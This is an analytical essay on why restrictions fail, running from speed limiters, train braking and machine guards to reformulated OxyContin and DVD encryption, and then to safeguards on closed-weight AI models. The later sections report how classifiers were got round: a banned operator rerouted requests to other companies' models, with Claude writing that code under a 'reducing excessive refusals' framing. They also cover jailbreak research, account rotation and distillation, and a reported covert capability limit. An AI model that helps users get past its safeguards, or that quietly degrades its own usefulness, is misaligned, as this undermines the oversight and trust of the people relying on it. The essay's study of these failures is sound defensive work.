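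Illinois lawmakers justify their programme partly with the finding that about 75% of drivers with suspended licences keep driving. This is a good argument against relying on suspension, but it also shows a weakness in the limiter law, because drivers get the device by applying for a special permit, and someone willing to drive without a licence can also drive without the permit.

The laws forbid offenders to switch to cars without limiters. Virginia requires a limiter in every car the participant owns and bars the participant from driving any car without one. New York's rule covers all vehicles registered in the owner's name, and the state can refuse a change of registration if it suspects the owner is trying to avoid the limiter. In Illinois, participants who drive a car without a limiter commit a misdemeanour, although they can get permission to drive an employer's vehicle for work. The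 limiter is a hard restriction, but these rules are ordinary deterrents that depend on the police noticing a violation. Streetsblog NYC doubts that an officer who stops a car in New York will know whether it should have a limiter.

No one has measured how often offenders with limiters switch cars, but the interlock figures allow a rough guess. Suppose that limiters reach a quarter of offenders and cut their serious speeding by 49%, as they did in the city's habitual-speeder vehicles, and that a quarter of the blocked speeding moves to other cars. Limiters would then prevent 0.25 × 0.49 × 0.75, or about 9%, of serious speeding by all these offenders.

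The switching term may be too pessimistic. An interlock can leave a drunk driver stranded, which is a strong reason to find another car, whereas a driver with a limiter still gets home, only later. The 49% may be too optimistic, because it comes from employees whose employer was monitoring them. Camera records may not reveal the switch, because New York's programme counts tickets by vehicle, so a speeder who borrows a car adds tickets to its owner's record.

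## Automatic train braking and defeated machine guards

A convicted driver can avoid an interlock or a speed limiter by borrowing another car. Train drivers cannot switch vehicles this way, because the railway assigns their trains and controls the track and signals. Automatic braking has helped Britain cut the risk from trains passing red signals by about 90% in two decades. Factory machines usually have a single owner too, but workers defeat many of the machines' guards because they get in the way of the job.

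### The signal at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 500, according to the rail industry magazine RailStaff (2017). Drivers had passed the same signal, SN109, at red eight times in the previous six years. The driver that morning had qualified only about two weeks earlier, so punishing or retraining the earlier drivers would not have prevented his mistake. The public inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, criticised both his training and the poor view of the signal.

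Most British trains then relied on the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which dates from the 1950s. RSSB's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), a guide from the rail industry's safety body, explains that a horn sounds in the cab about 180 metres before a signal at yellow or red. If the driver doesn't press a button within two to three seconds, the emergency brake comes on. But AWS gives the same warning for both colours, and a driver who presses the button can carry on through a red signal. On a busy line with many yellow signals, pressing it easily becomes a habit.

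British Rail had planned to install a stronger system nationwide, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed throughout the journey. It dropped that plan, and Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* describes the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) as a simple, cheap and less effective substitute. Regulations made in 1999 required TPWS by the end of 2003, or ATP wherever it was reasonably practicable. TPWS at signal SN109 would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove collision.

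### How TPWS stops a train

TPWS uses pairs of transmitter loops between the rails and a receiver under the front of the train. One pair, called the train stop, is at the signal and is switched on only while the signal is red. If a train passes over the loops while they are on, it brakes automatically, whatever the driver does.

At high speed, that would often be too late, so many signals also have a speed trap further back, made of two loops. The first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast to stop in time, and the brakes come on. The distance between the loops sets the speed limit. If the loops were 20 metres apart and the timer ran for one second, any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, would brake. Freight trains take longer to stop, so their timers run longer. A timer of 1.25 seconds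 would lower the limit to 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph.

RSSB stresses that TPWS is designed to stop trains before they reach the point where they could hit another train, not to stop them from passing red signals. A minister told the House of Lords that TPWS was effective up to about 75 mph, and that an extended version could handle 100 mph (Hansard, 2000). The Office of Rail and Road's *Train Protection Systems* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, explains that the law requires train stops only at signals where a train that passes could hit an oncoming, crossing or converging train. Signals where the only danger is a rear-end collision are exempt.

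Drivers can override the system so that trains can pass a signal that has failed at red. With the signaller's permission, a driver presses a button that disables the train stop for about 20 seconds in most passenger trains and 60 seconds in most freight trains. The switches that turn TPWS off completely cannot be reached from the driving seat. Companies may not legally run trains without a working protection system, but a train that develops a fault on the way may finish its journey or go to a depot under precautions such as a lower speed.

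### Measured and estimated effects

In 2002 the rail industry estimated that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that full ATP could prevent, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). The forecast left out risks that ATP could not prevent either. The same answer reports that a government advisory commission thought a stronger European system would reduce the number of trains on busy high-speed lines, push passengers onto the more dangerous roads and cause more deaths overall. A restriction can therefore be undermined even when the person it restrains has no alternative, because other people, in this case passengers, can switch to something more dangerous.

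RailStaff reported in 2017 that the risk from trains passing red signals had fallen by 90% in 20 years and that nobody had died in such an accident since Ladbroke Grove. It credits TPWS, better briefing and driver training, but nobody ran a trial to separate their effects. Later figures suggest that the other measures mattered. RSSB puts the risk in 2024/25 at 52% of its level in 2006, when TPWS was already in place across the network, so the original installation can't explain that drop.

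Drivers still pass red signals regularly. RSSB counted 306 cases in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before, and its *SPAD Risk Subgroup* page attributes about 30% of the remaining train accident risk to them. Automatic braking also depends on the grip between wheel and rail. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a passenger train with its emergency brake on slid on slippery rails past the place where it should have stopped and hit another train, and one passenger died. The line had a more advanced system than TPWS.

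### Reset and continue

After TPWS stops a train, the driver is supposed to call the signaller before moving again, but the original equipment does not enforce this. Once the driver has pressed the acknowledgement button, the brakes release 60 seconds after they came on, and the driver can then continue towards the danger. The industry calls this "reset and continue".

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 27/2007* (2007) describes how a freight driver passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, in August 2006. He had stopped where he couldn't see his own signal and mistook a green signal beside it for his. TPWS halted the train 35 metres past the red signal. The driver reset the equipment at once, without speaking to the signaller, and drove on to the next station, where he stopped at a signal that had since changed to red. Nobody was hurt. The Branch concluded that he was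 probably confused, and the design of the cab made confusion easy. On the standard control panel, the same light flashes whether AWS or TPWS has applied the brakes, and no sound accompanies a TPWS stop.

Engineers responded by changing the panel. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)* describes a project from 2007 to 2009 to develop panels that would help drivers work out why the train had braked. The enhanced panel now in some cabs has separate lights for a red signal, excessive speed and an AWS warning, and a recorded voice tells the driver to contact the signaller. This helps a confused driver, but it adds a warning to a hard restriction, and a driver who understood the warning could still ignore it.

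Another crew went further and disabled the equipment. In March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train was approaching Wootton Bassett junction in Wiltshire at 59 mph when the driver failed to acknowledge an AWS warning about a temporary speed limit. The brakes came on automatically. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the crew then released them in a way that also left TPWS unable to stop the train. The train passed the next signal at red and stopped across the junction, which another train had crossed 44 seconds earlier. The two trains were carrying 717 passengers.

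Network Rail, which runs the tracks, then banned the charter company from the entire network. Signallers can enforce such a ban by holding a train at a red signal, and the company has nowhere else to run its trains, whereas a driver with a suspended licence can still take a car out.

### Positive train control

The American equivalent, positive train control (PTC), uses radio and computers to work out where a train must slow or stop, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. PTC is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position, according to *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

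Congress required PTC in 2008 on main lines that carry regular passenger trains or the most toxic cargoes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives the original deadline as the end of 2015, which Congress later moved to 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. The delay led to the deaths of three passengers in December 2017, when an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph and derailed onto a motorway. PTC was not yet working on that line. Transport Topics reported that railroads had PTC running on all 57,536 required route miles in December 2020. Those miles make up about 40% of the American network.

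NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented. An NTSB member quoted in METRO Magazine said they killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700. These accidents happened on trains or lines without working PTC, so they show how much harm the system might prevent rather than how much it has prevented. They averaged about three accidents and six deaths a year, so a year or two without one would be weak evidence that PTC works.

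Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or road users at level crossings, and PTC isn't designed to protect either group. It also doesn't detect most mechanical faults. The freight train that derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had working PTC and was travelling below the speed limit, but a wheel bearing had overheated. Business Insurance's *Technology helps reduce railroad risks* reports that experts expect PTC to reduce railroads' liability significantly but don't consider it a cure-all.

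### Guards that slow the work

Many factory machines have a guard that works much like an interlock. A switch on the door of a lathe, for example, cuts the power when the door opens, so that nobody can reach in while the lathe is turning. A worker can defeat the guard by bridging the switch, so that the machine runs with the door open, or by removing the guard.

The best-known estimate of how often guards are defeated comes from Germany, where industrial accident insurers had noticed the problem in their accident investigations. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines in more detail. *Machine safety* (2012), in the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, reports that about 37% of protective devices were defeated, temporarily or permanently. Defeated devices were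 also widespread on newer machines.

The 37% is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on opinion. Respondents to the general questionnaire, which DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, has published, estimated what percentage of guards were permanently defeated and what percentage temporarily. Safety experts know factories well, but they may remember the bad ones best and may miss defeated guards that workers restore before an inspection. The study also covered only metalworking firms. DGUV still called it the only systematic study of the subject when reporting on a new survey, which ran from late 2019 to summer 2022 and covered all industries. The new survey recruited 839 participants through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media advertising, so it also relied on the opinions of people who chose to answer, and differences from the first survey would be hard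 to interpret.

If the estimate is roughly right, guards are in place and working most of the time on about 63% of the devices. They probably prevent less than 63% of the injuries they could, because workers tend to defeat them while setting up a machine, adjusting it or looking for a fault, when they also have most reason to put their hands near moving parts. KANBrief attributes the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to do these jobs. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, adds cleaning to the list and explains that workers come to see a guard as harassment when it makes their work difficult or impossible.

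A restriction can therefore fail even when one party owns the machine. The employer can inspect it every day, but may choose not to if a bridged switch keeps production moving. On a railway, the driver gains almost nothing by passing a red signal, the signaller can usually see that it has happened, and a separate company controls the track. The train figures also come largely from drivers who made mistakes and would have stopped if they had noticed the signal, so they are weak evidence of how well automatic braking would work against a driver determined to crash.

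AI safeguards face more deliberate opposition, even on a developer's own servers, because some users are actively trying to get round them.

German safety specialists recommend designing machines so that workers have less reason to defeat the guards, for instance by including a slow, safe mode for setup. This should help with workers who only want to finish a job. An AI developer could likewise avoid blocking legitimate biology questions so that fewer researchers look for an unrestricted model, but this would not satisfy someone who wants the dangerous answer.

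## Reformulated OxyContin and copy-protected DVDs

Railways and factory owners can inspect their equipment, but nobody supervises painkillers or DVDs after they are sold. In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a widely misused painkiller, made the pill harder to crush. People misused OxyContin less, but many moved to other drugs, and total overdose deaths did not detectably fall. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, but a single program that removed the encryption spread around the world. Similarly, people who want to misuse an open-weight AI model can switch to a different model or use a copy from which someone else has removed the restrictions.

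### A pill that is harder to crush

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid, which an intact pill releases over 12 hours. Each pill therefore holds a large dose, and people who crushed the original version could take all of it at once. In August 2010, Purdue Pharma stopped shipping the original version and replaced it with a pill that turns gummy when crushed. Patients and pharmacies couldn't opt out, so the restriction soon covered almost all OxyContin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that the original version made up only 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions by January 2011.

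The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin itself. In a national survey, self-reported misuse of the drug fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some users found ways around the new formulation and shared them online, but these took considerable time and effort. The new formulation did nothing to stop people from swallowing too many pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* points out that most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve snorting, smoking or injecting drugs made to be swallowed.

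### The rise in heroin deaths

The whole country got the new pill at the same time, so researchers had no region without it to use as a control. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse from 2004 to 2009, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the reformulation led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the highest rates.

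After OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, heroin deaths rose more in states where misuse of the drug had been more common. Before then, heroin death rates had almost no correlation with OxyContin misuse. Each extra percentage point of misuse before the reformulation was associated with a 0.8-point drop in misuse afterwards and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. In a population of 100,000, a 0.8-point drop is 800 people, so this works out to roughly three more heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. The result held up when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and when they adjusted for misuse of painkillers in general.

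They also estimated that in a state with no OxyContin misuse, heroin deaths would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013, compared with an actual national increase of 101%. The new pill could therefore explain as much as 80% of the increase, though this is an extrapolation, since no such state exists. Total overdose deaths did not change detectably, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall or rise.

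*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) estimates when trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. For each possible date from 2009 to 2011, it fits one trend before the date and another after it, then selects the date with the strongest evidence of a break. The break came in August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and in September for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracked showed a significant downturn at that time, which makes a general crackdown on prescribing a less likely explanation.

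Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, but their statistics show only that the national trend in combined deaths had no detectable break. The results by state are more informative. Among states with high oxycodone use, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation in those with few earlier heroin deaths, a sign that heroin was hard to get. Growth did not slow in those with many earlier heroin deaths. The new pill therefore seems to have done more good where heroin was scarce.

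### A more dangerous substitute

The formula for the share of misuse prevented treats every substitute as equally harmful. To count harm instead of misuse, the last term also needs the relative danger of the substitute:

share of harm prevented = coverage × effect while attached × (1 − share who switch × relative harm of the substitute)

Evans and colleagues roughly estimated the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.15% for people who misuse painkillers and 0.5% for heroin users, which makes heroin about 3.3 times as deadly. If a new pill stopped 100,000 people from misusing painkillers, it would prevent 150 deaths a year. But if 30,000 of them switched to heroin, 150 of those people would die each year, cancelling the benefit even though the other 70,000 had stopped. If more than 30% switched, total deaths would rise. If the heroin supply then became twice as deadly, the break-even point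 would drop to 15%.

These risks are uncertain, partly because surveys miss many heroin users and so exaggerate the risk to each one. Still, switching on this scale is plausible among heavy users. In a survey of people in treatment that both research teams cite, about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had chosen heroin. A much smaller share of people who misuse painkillers occasionally ever move to heroin.

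Switching can also reduce harm. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* gives the example of people who benefit from replacing sugary drinks with low-calorie ones. Similarly, a blocked AI user who switches to a much weaker model may get less dangerous help, so a restriction can be useful even if everyone it blocks switches to another model.

### Later evidence and criticism

Both research teams thought the new pill might eventually save lives because fewer people would start misusing OxyContin. But Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the state comparison to 2017 and found that total overdose deaths rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. So did deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers mixed into heroin and other drugs. First-time admissions for opioid treatment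 also rose faster in those states, which is hard to reconcile with a drop in new users.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, enough to more than double the death rate in 2017. They think demand from former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market and encouraged suppliers to adopt fentanyl. The 2017 estimate is less reliable than the earlier results because it again relies on a hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse, and because other differences between the states could have affected death rates over seven years.

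The most serious objection concerns generic oxycodone, which other companies kept selling in crushable form. Zhang and Guth (2021) report in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* that OxyContin accounted for only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% by strength. Using sales records for 379 metropolitan areas, they estimate that generic pills replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. Heroin deaths later rose in areas with heavy exposure to generic oxycodone, but exposure to OxyContin did not predict heroin deaths. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their analysis, they reproduced the earlier researchers' result. They conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths.

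However, Zhang and Guth measure generic misuse only indirectly. The national survey asked about Percocet and two similar brands, and they argue that people who took generics answered yes because "Percs" was the street name. Areas with more OxyContin misuse also tended to have more generic misuse, so the two are hard to separate.

A study of West Virginia also casts doubt on the timing. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that the shift from prescription to illegal opioids in the state's overdose deaths fitted the peak in pill shipments in the third quarter of 2011 better than it fitted the reformulation a year earlier. The difference in fit was modest, and the study covered only one state.

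The critics have weakened the claim that reformulating OxyContin caused the heroin epidemic, but they haven't shown that the reformulation saved lives overall. If Zhang and Guth are right, the restriction failed mainly because it covered only one brand and the same pharmacies sold an almost identical product.

### One break for every disc

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show the films and owners couldn't simply copy them. American law in principle made it a crime to develop a program that removed the encryption, but from 1999 one called DeCSS spread across websites and discussion groups, and people printed its code on T-shirts.

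Four Microsoft researchers drew a general argument from cases like this one. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, start from three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed film, song or program will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link them to one another.

They use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share such copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. If the assumptions hold, one person with the skill to extract a film can supply everyone else, and the protection on the remaining discs no longer matters to anyone who can get the extracted copy. *DarkNet* (2002), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concludes that copy protection has to be perfect where file sharing is widespread.

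The argument covers leaks of both decryption tools and films. A program such as DeCSS works on every disc with the same encryption, and Biddle and colleagues call a system with this flaw "break-once, break everywhere". A better design would make each player different, so that a method for defeating one wouldn't work on the next. But this wouldn't protect a film that somebody had already extracted, because the copied file has no encryption left to defeat.

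### Protection against casual copying

Defenders of copy protection can reply that it doesn't have to stop experts. Most people who own a DVD won't look for a special program to copy it, and a studio makes money if it stops people who would otherwise copy discs for friends. Biddle and colleagues partly agree. They write that even weak protection is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, because a copy made in one group doesn't reach the others.

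DVDs also sold very well despite the broken encryption, which fits the reply but is poor evidence that encryption was the reason. Renting a film cost a few dollars, and most home users in 2002 still had 56-kilobit-per-second modems. Downloading a film compressed to 700 megabytes would have taken them about 28 hours. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about a minute. Biddle and colleagues don't measure how many owners the encryption stopped, and they concede that the effect of such systems on copying is hard to quantify.

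The history of Napster, a music-sharing service, is better evidence that inconvenience deters people. Users kept the songs on their own computers, but Napster ran a central index for finding them. When courts made the company block copyrighted songs, the selection shrank and people left. Songs had become harder to find, though they were still as easy to copy. Later networks such as Gnutella had no central index for a court to shut down, but a small minority of users supplied most of the files, and copyright holders could sue them.

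Copy protection can also drive honest customers away. Biddle and colleagues point out that a song with restrictions is less useful than the same song without them, so a seller who adds protection makes the illegal copy more attractive. They expected that vendors would usually make more money selling unprotected files.

Stopping most casual copiers would be a success for a studio even if a few experts got through, because each illegal copy costs it at most one sale. A safeguard against biological weapons has less room for failure because one determined user could do enormous harm. Restrictions may not stop casual users for long either, if a search engine leads them to a copy that an expert has already made.

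### Defeating a restriction once

Suppose that 5,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of defeating a restriction. If it is an ignition interlock, about five of them end up with an unrestricted car, because each driver has to defeat the device in his or her own car. If it protects a file, what matters is whether anyone succeeds:

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Once one person succeeds and shares the result, all 5,000 can use it. Making the restriction ten times harder to defeat lowers the chance of a break to about 39%, but with 50,000 users the chance returns to 99.3%. These figures assume that people try independently and that whoever succeeds shares the result. Having more users makes it more likely that somebody breaks the protection on a file, whereas the share of drivers who beat an interlock doesn't rise with the number of drivers.

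The OxyContin pill falls between the two. Users could copy instructions for getting around the new formulation, but they had to repeat the work for each dose.

| Restriction | What others can reuse | What each person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition interlock | Advice on cheating | Defeat the device in their own car |
| Reformulated pill | Instructions | Repeat the work for every dose |
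| Encrypted disc | The program | Run it on each disc |
| Film that someone has extracted | The film itself | Find and download it |

An open-weight model with its refusals removed belongs in the last row, and people already post such copies on hosting sites. One altered model can answer any number of different requests, whereas each new film must be copied separately.

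## Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

Users of a closed-weight model never get a file they could share, unlike someone who extracts a film from a DVD. The developer keeps control of both the model and access to it. This control has worked fairly well for blocking particular kinds of dangerous requests and for repairing safeguards that fail. It has worked badly for keeping banned people out, and it cannot stop competitors from building similar models with fewer restrictions.

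### What a developer can do

A developer that holds the weights can screen requests and answers with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks those that look dangerous. The developer can also ask users to identify themselves, close accounts, fix a safeguard for everyone at once, and withdraw the model.

A classifier applies to every request, whoever sends it, so a banned user who returns under a new name faces the same block as before. Closing an account does not stop the person from opening another.

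### Mythos for some, Fable for everyone

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used all of these powers in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not put the model on general sale, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the first organisations to get access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others joined them, and Anthropic later added about 150.

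On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. The two differ mainly in the software around the weights, so someone who stole the weights would have something close to Mythos.

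Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

With this arrangement, Anthropic supplies the substitute, whereas Purdue couldn't choose what former OxyContin users would take next, and many took heroin. A user whose request is diverted from Fable gets a usable answer from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous, and so has less reason to look elsewhere. But many harmless requests also go to the weaker model, because Anthropic set the classifiers to catch even requests that were probably innocent. At launch, they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

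Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect an attack before many people use it, and it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to help with detection. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the model, and attackers can spend far more than 1,000 hours looking.

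A jailbreak can spread as DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, did. But the film studios couldn't change the encryption on discs they had already sold, whereas a developer can change its classifiers as soon as it learns of the jailbreak.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing Fable 5.

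The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable returned on 1 July with the classifier in place for all users.

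If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, neither the order nor the new classifier could have affected the copies people downloaded in those three days.

The government was worried about foreign users, but the withdrawal also cut off American customers for 19 days, because the developer can learn little about a user from their account.

Control of the servers also lets a developer restrict a model without telling anyone. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited how useful Fable was for AI research. The company reversed the policy within about a day of the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage.

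Restricting only the strongest model doesn't work for long, because weaker classes of model improve too. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from the class below, with its safeguards off, outperforms Mythos 5.1 on a protein-design test and two hacking tests, scoring 67.6% against 61.7% on one of the latter. Security teams now also have to apply for the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

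### Banned users who come back

Most of what is known about repeat offenders comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new consumer accounts under new identities.

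The classifier was a bigger obstacle than the ban. The operator got around it by changing the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the virologists' later research documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

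Other blocked users settle for a weaker model from the same company. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with only two of Anthropic's weakest Claude models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The company is judging its own product, but the estimate is plausible because these older models couldn't do expert-level biology, which also made them less harmful than the models they replaced.

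Accounts are also easy to replace. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them to mass-produce fake news. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, so losing one account would have reduced the traffic by only about 0.03% on average.

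Some offenders misuse a model through someone else's account. A French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use Claude, to attack European political parties and media for a month. The requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners, so the account that a ban would normally target belonged to a victim.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports "recidivism" by a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. Developers can respond by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was producing fake grassroots posts about politics.

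### No reoffending rate

No developer appears to have published the share of banned users who return, or compared banned users with similar users it didn't ban. There are therefore no AI figures comparable to the 2.4% and 6.7% from the first Maryland interlock trial.

The published figures count enforcement actions, not how many people stopped misusing AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, which were only some of its bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700.

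A reoffending rate would be hard to measure because banned AI users come back under different names, and the developer can count a return only if it recognises the person. Each return it misses makes the measured rate too low. Courts, by contrast, know whom they have convicted, and the police usually record a second arrest under the same name. OpenAI found, for example, that one operation had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese influence campaign, but this was not enough to establish that the two were connected.

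The threat reports probably make offenders look more persistent than most of them are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so a person who gave up after one ban is unlikely to appear among them. Many casual misusers may well give up, as many Napster users did when songs became harder to find, but with biological weapons the persistent minority matters most.

Anthropic now makes some suspicious accounts verify their identity and bans those that don't. Checking more accounts would make bans more effective, since a new identity is harder to get than a new email address. But one criminal group in Anthropic's report had already used automation to get past identity checks at other online businesses.

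### Stolen weights

A developer loses all of these powers over any copy of the weights that somebody else obtains. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers it had vetted. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, and they spread through file sharing. Anthropic's vetted partners use Mythos through a service, so a dishonest partner can misuse the model but has no weights to post.

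Thieves can still break in. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND, define five levels of security by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who try many targets and take what is easy
3. organised criminals and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. operations to which those states give top priority

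RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* predicted that the highest of its five security levels would require years of investment and probably help from governments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should withstand sophisticated attackers other than states, except for sophisticated insiders. Because of that exception, Anthropic's security falls a little short of the report's third level.

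In a later case described by Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. The group wanted access, not the weights, and it was not a state, so its failure is weak evidence about the two highest levels.

### Copying by distillation

Through distillation, a competitor can copy much of a model's ability from its answers alone. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this secretly since February 2026, and gives totals for five of them:

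| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a related charge from Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the American government, that Moonshot used Fable's best answers to improve Kimi K3. The article includes no reply from Moonshot. Anthropic's evidence supports Kratsios's charge only in part, because the vast majority of the requests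 it describes went to Anthropic's Opus models, not to Fable. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and no outside body has published a check of its figures.

Safeguards don't carry over to the copy, so the risk depends largely on whether dangerous skills do. The Decoder suggests that Fable's classifiers may have prevented those skills from being copied. If Claude's answers about hacking never reached Moonshot, Kimi K3 couldn't learn from them. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but scored only 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, where the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. The American models reached the most serious level of attack on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. But the gap could have other causes, such as less computing power or less training on hacking.

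However, Anthropic found in its own research that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either, because general reasoning is useful across subjects. Both accounts could be partly right, in which case classifiers would delay the transfer of dangerous skills but not prevent it.

Classifiers also protect a model only if similar models have them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

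### Four to seven months

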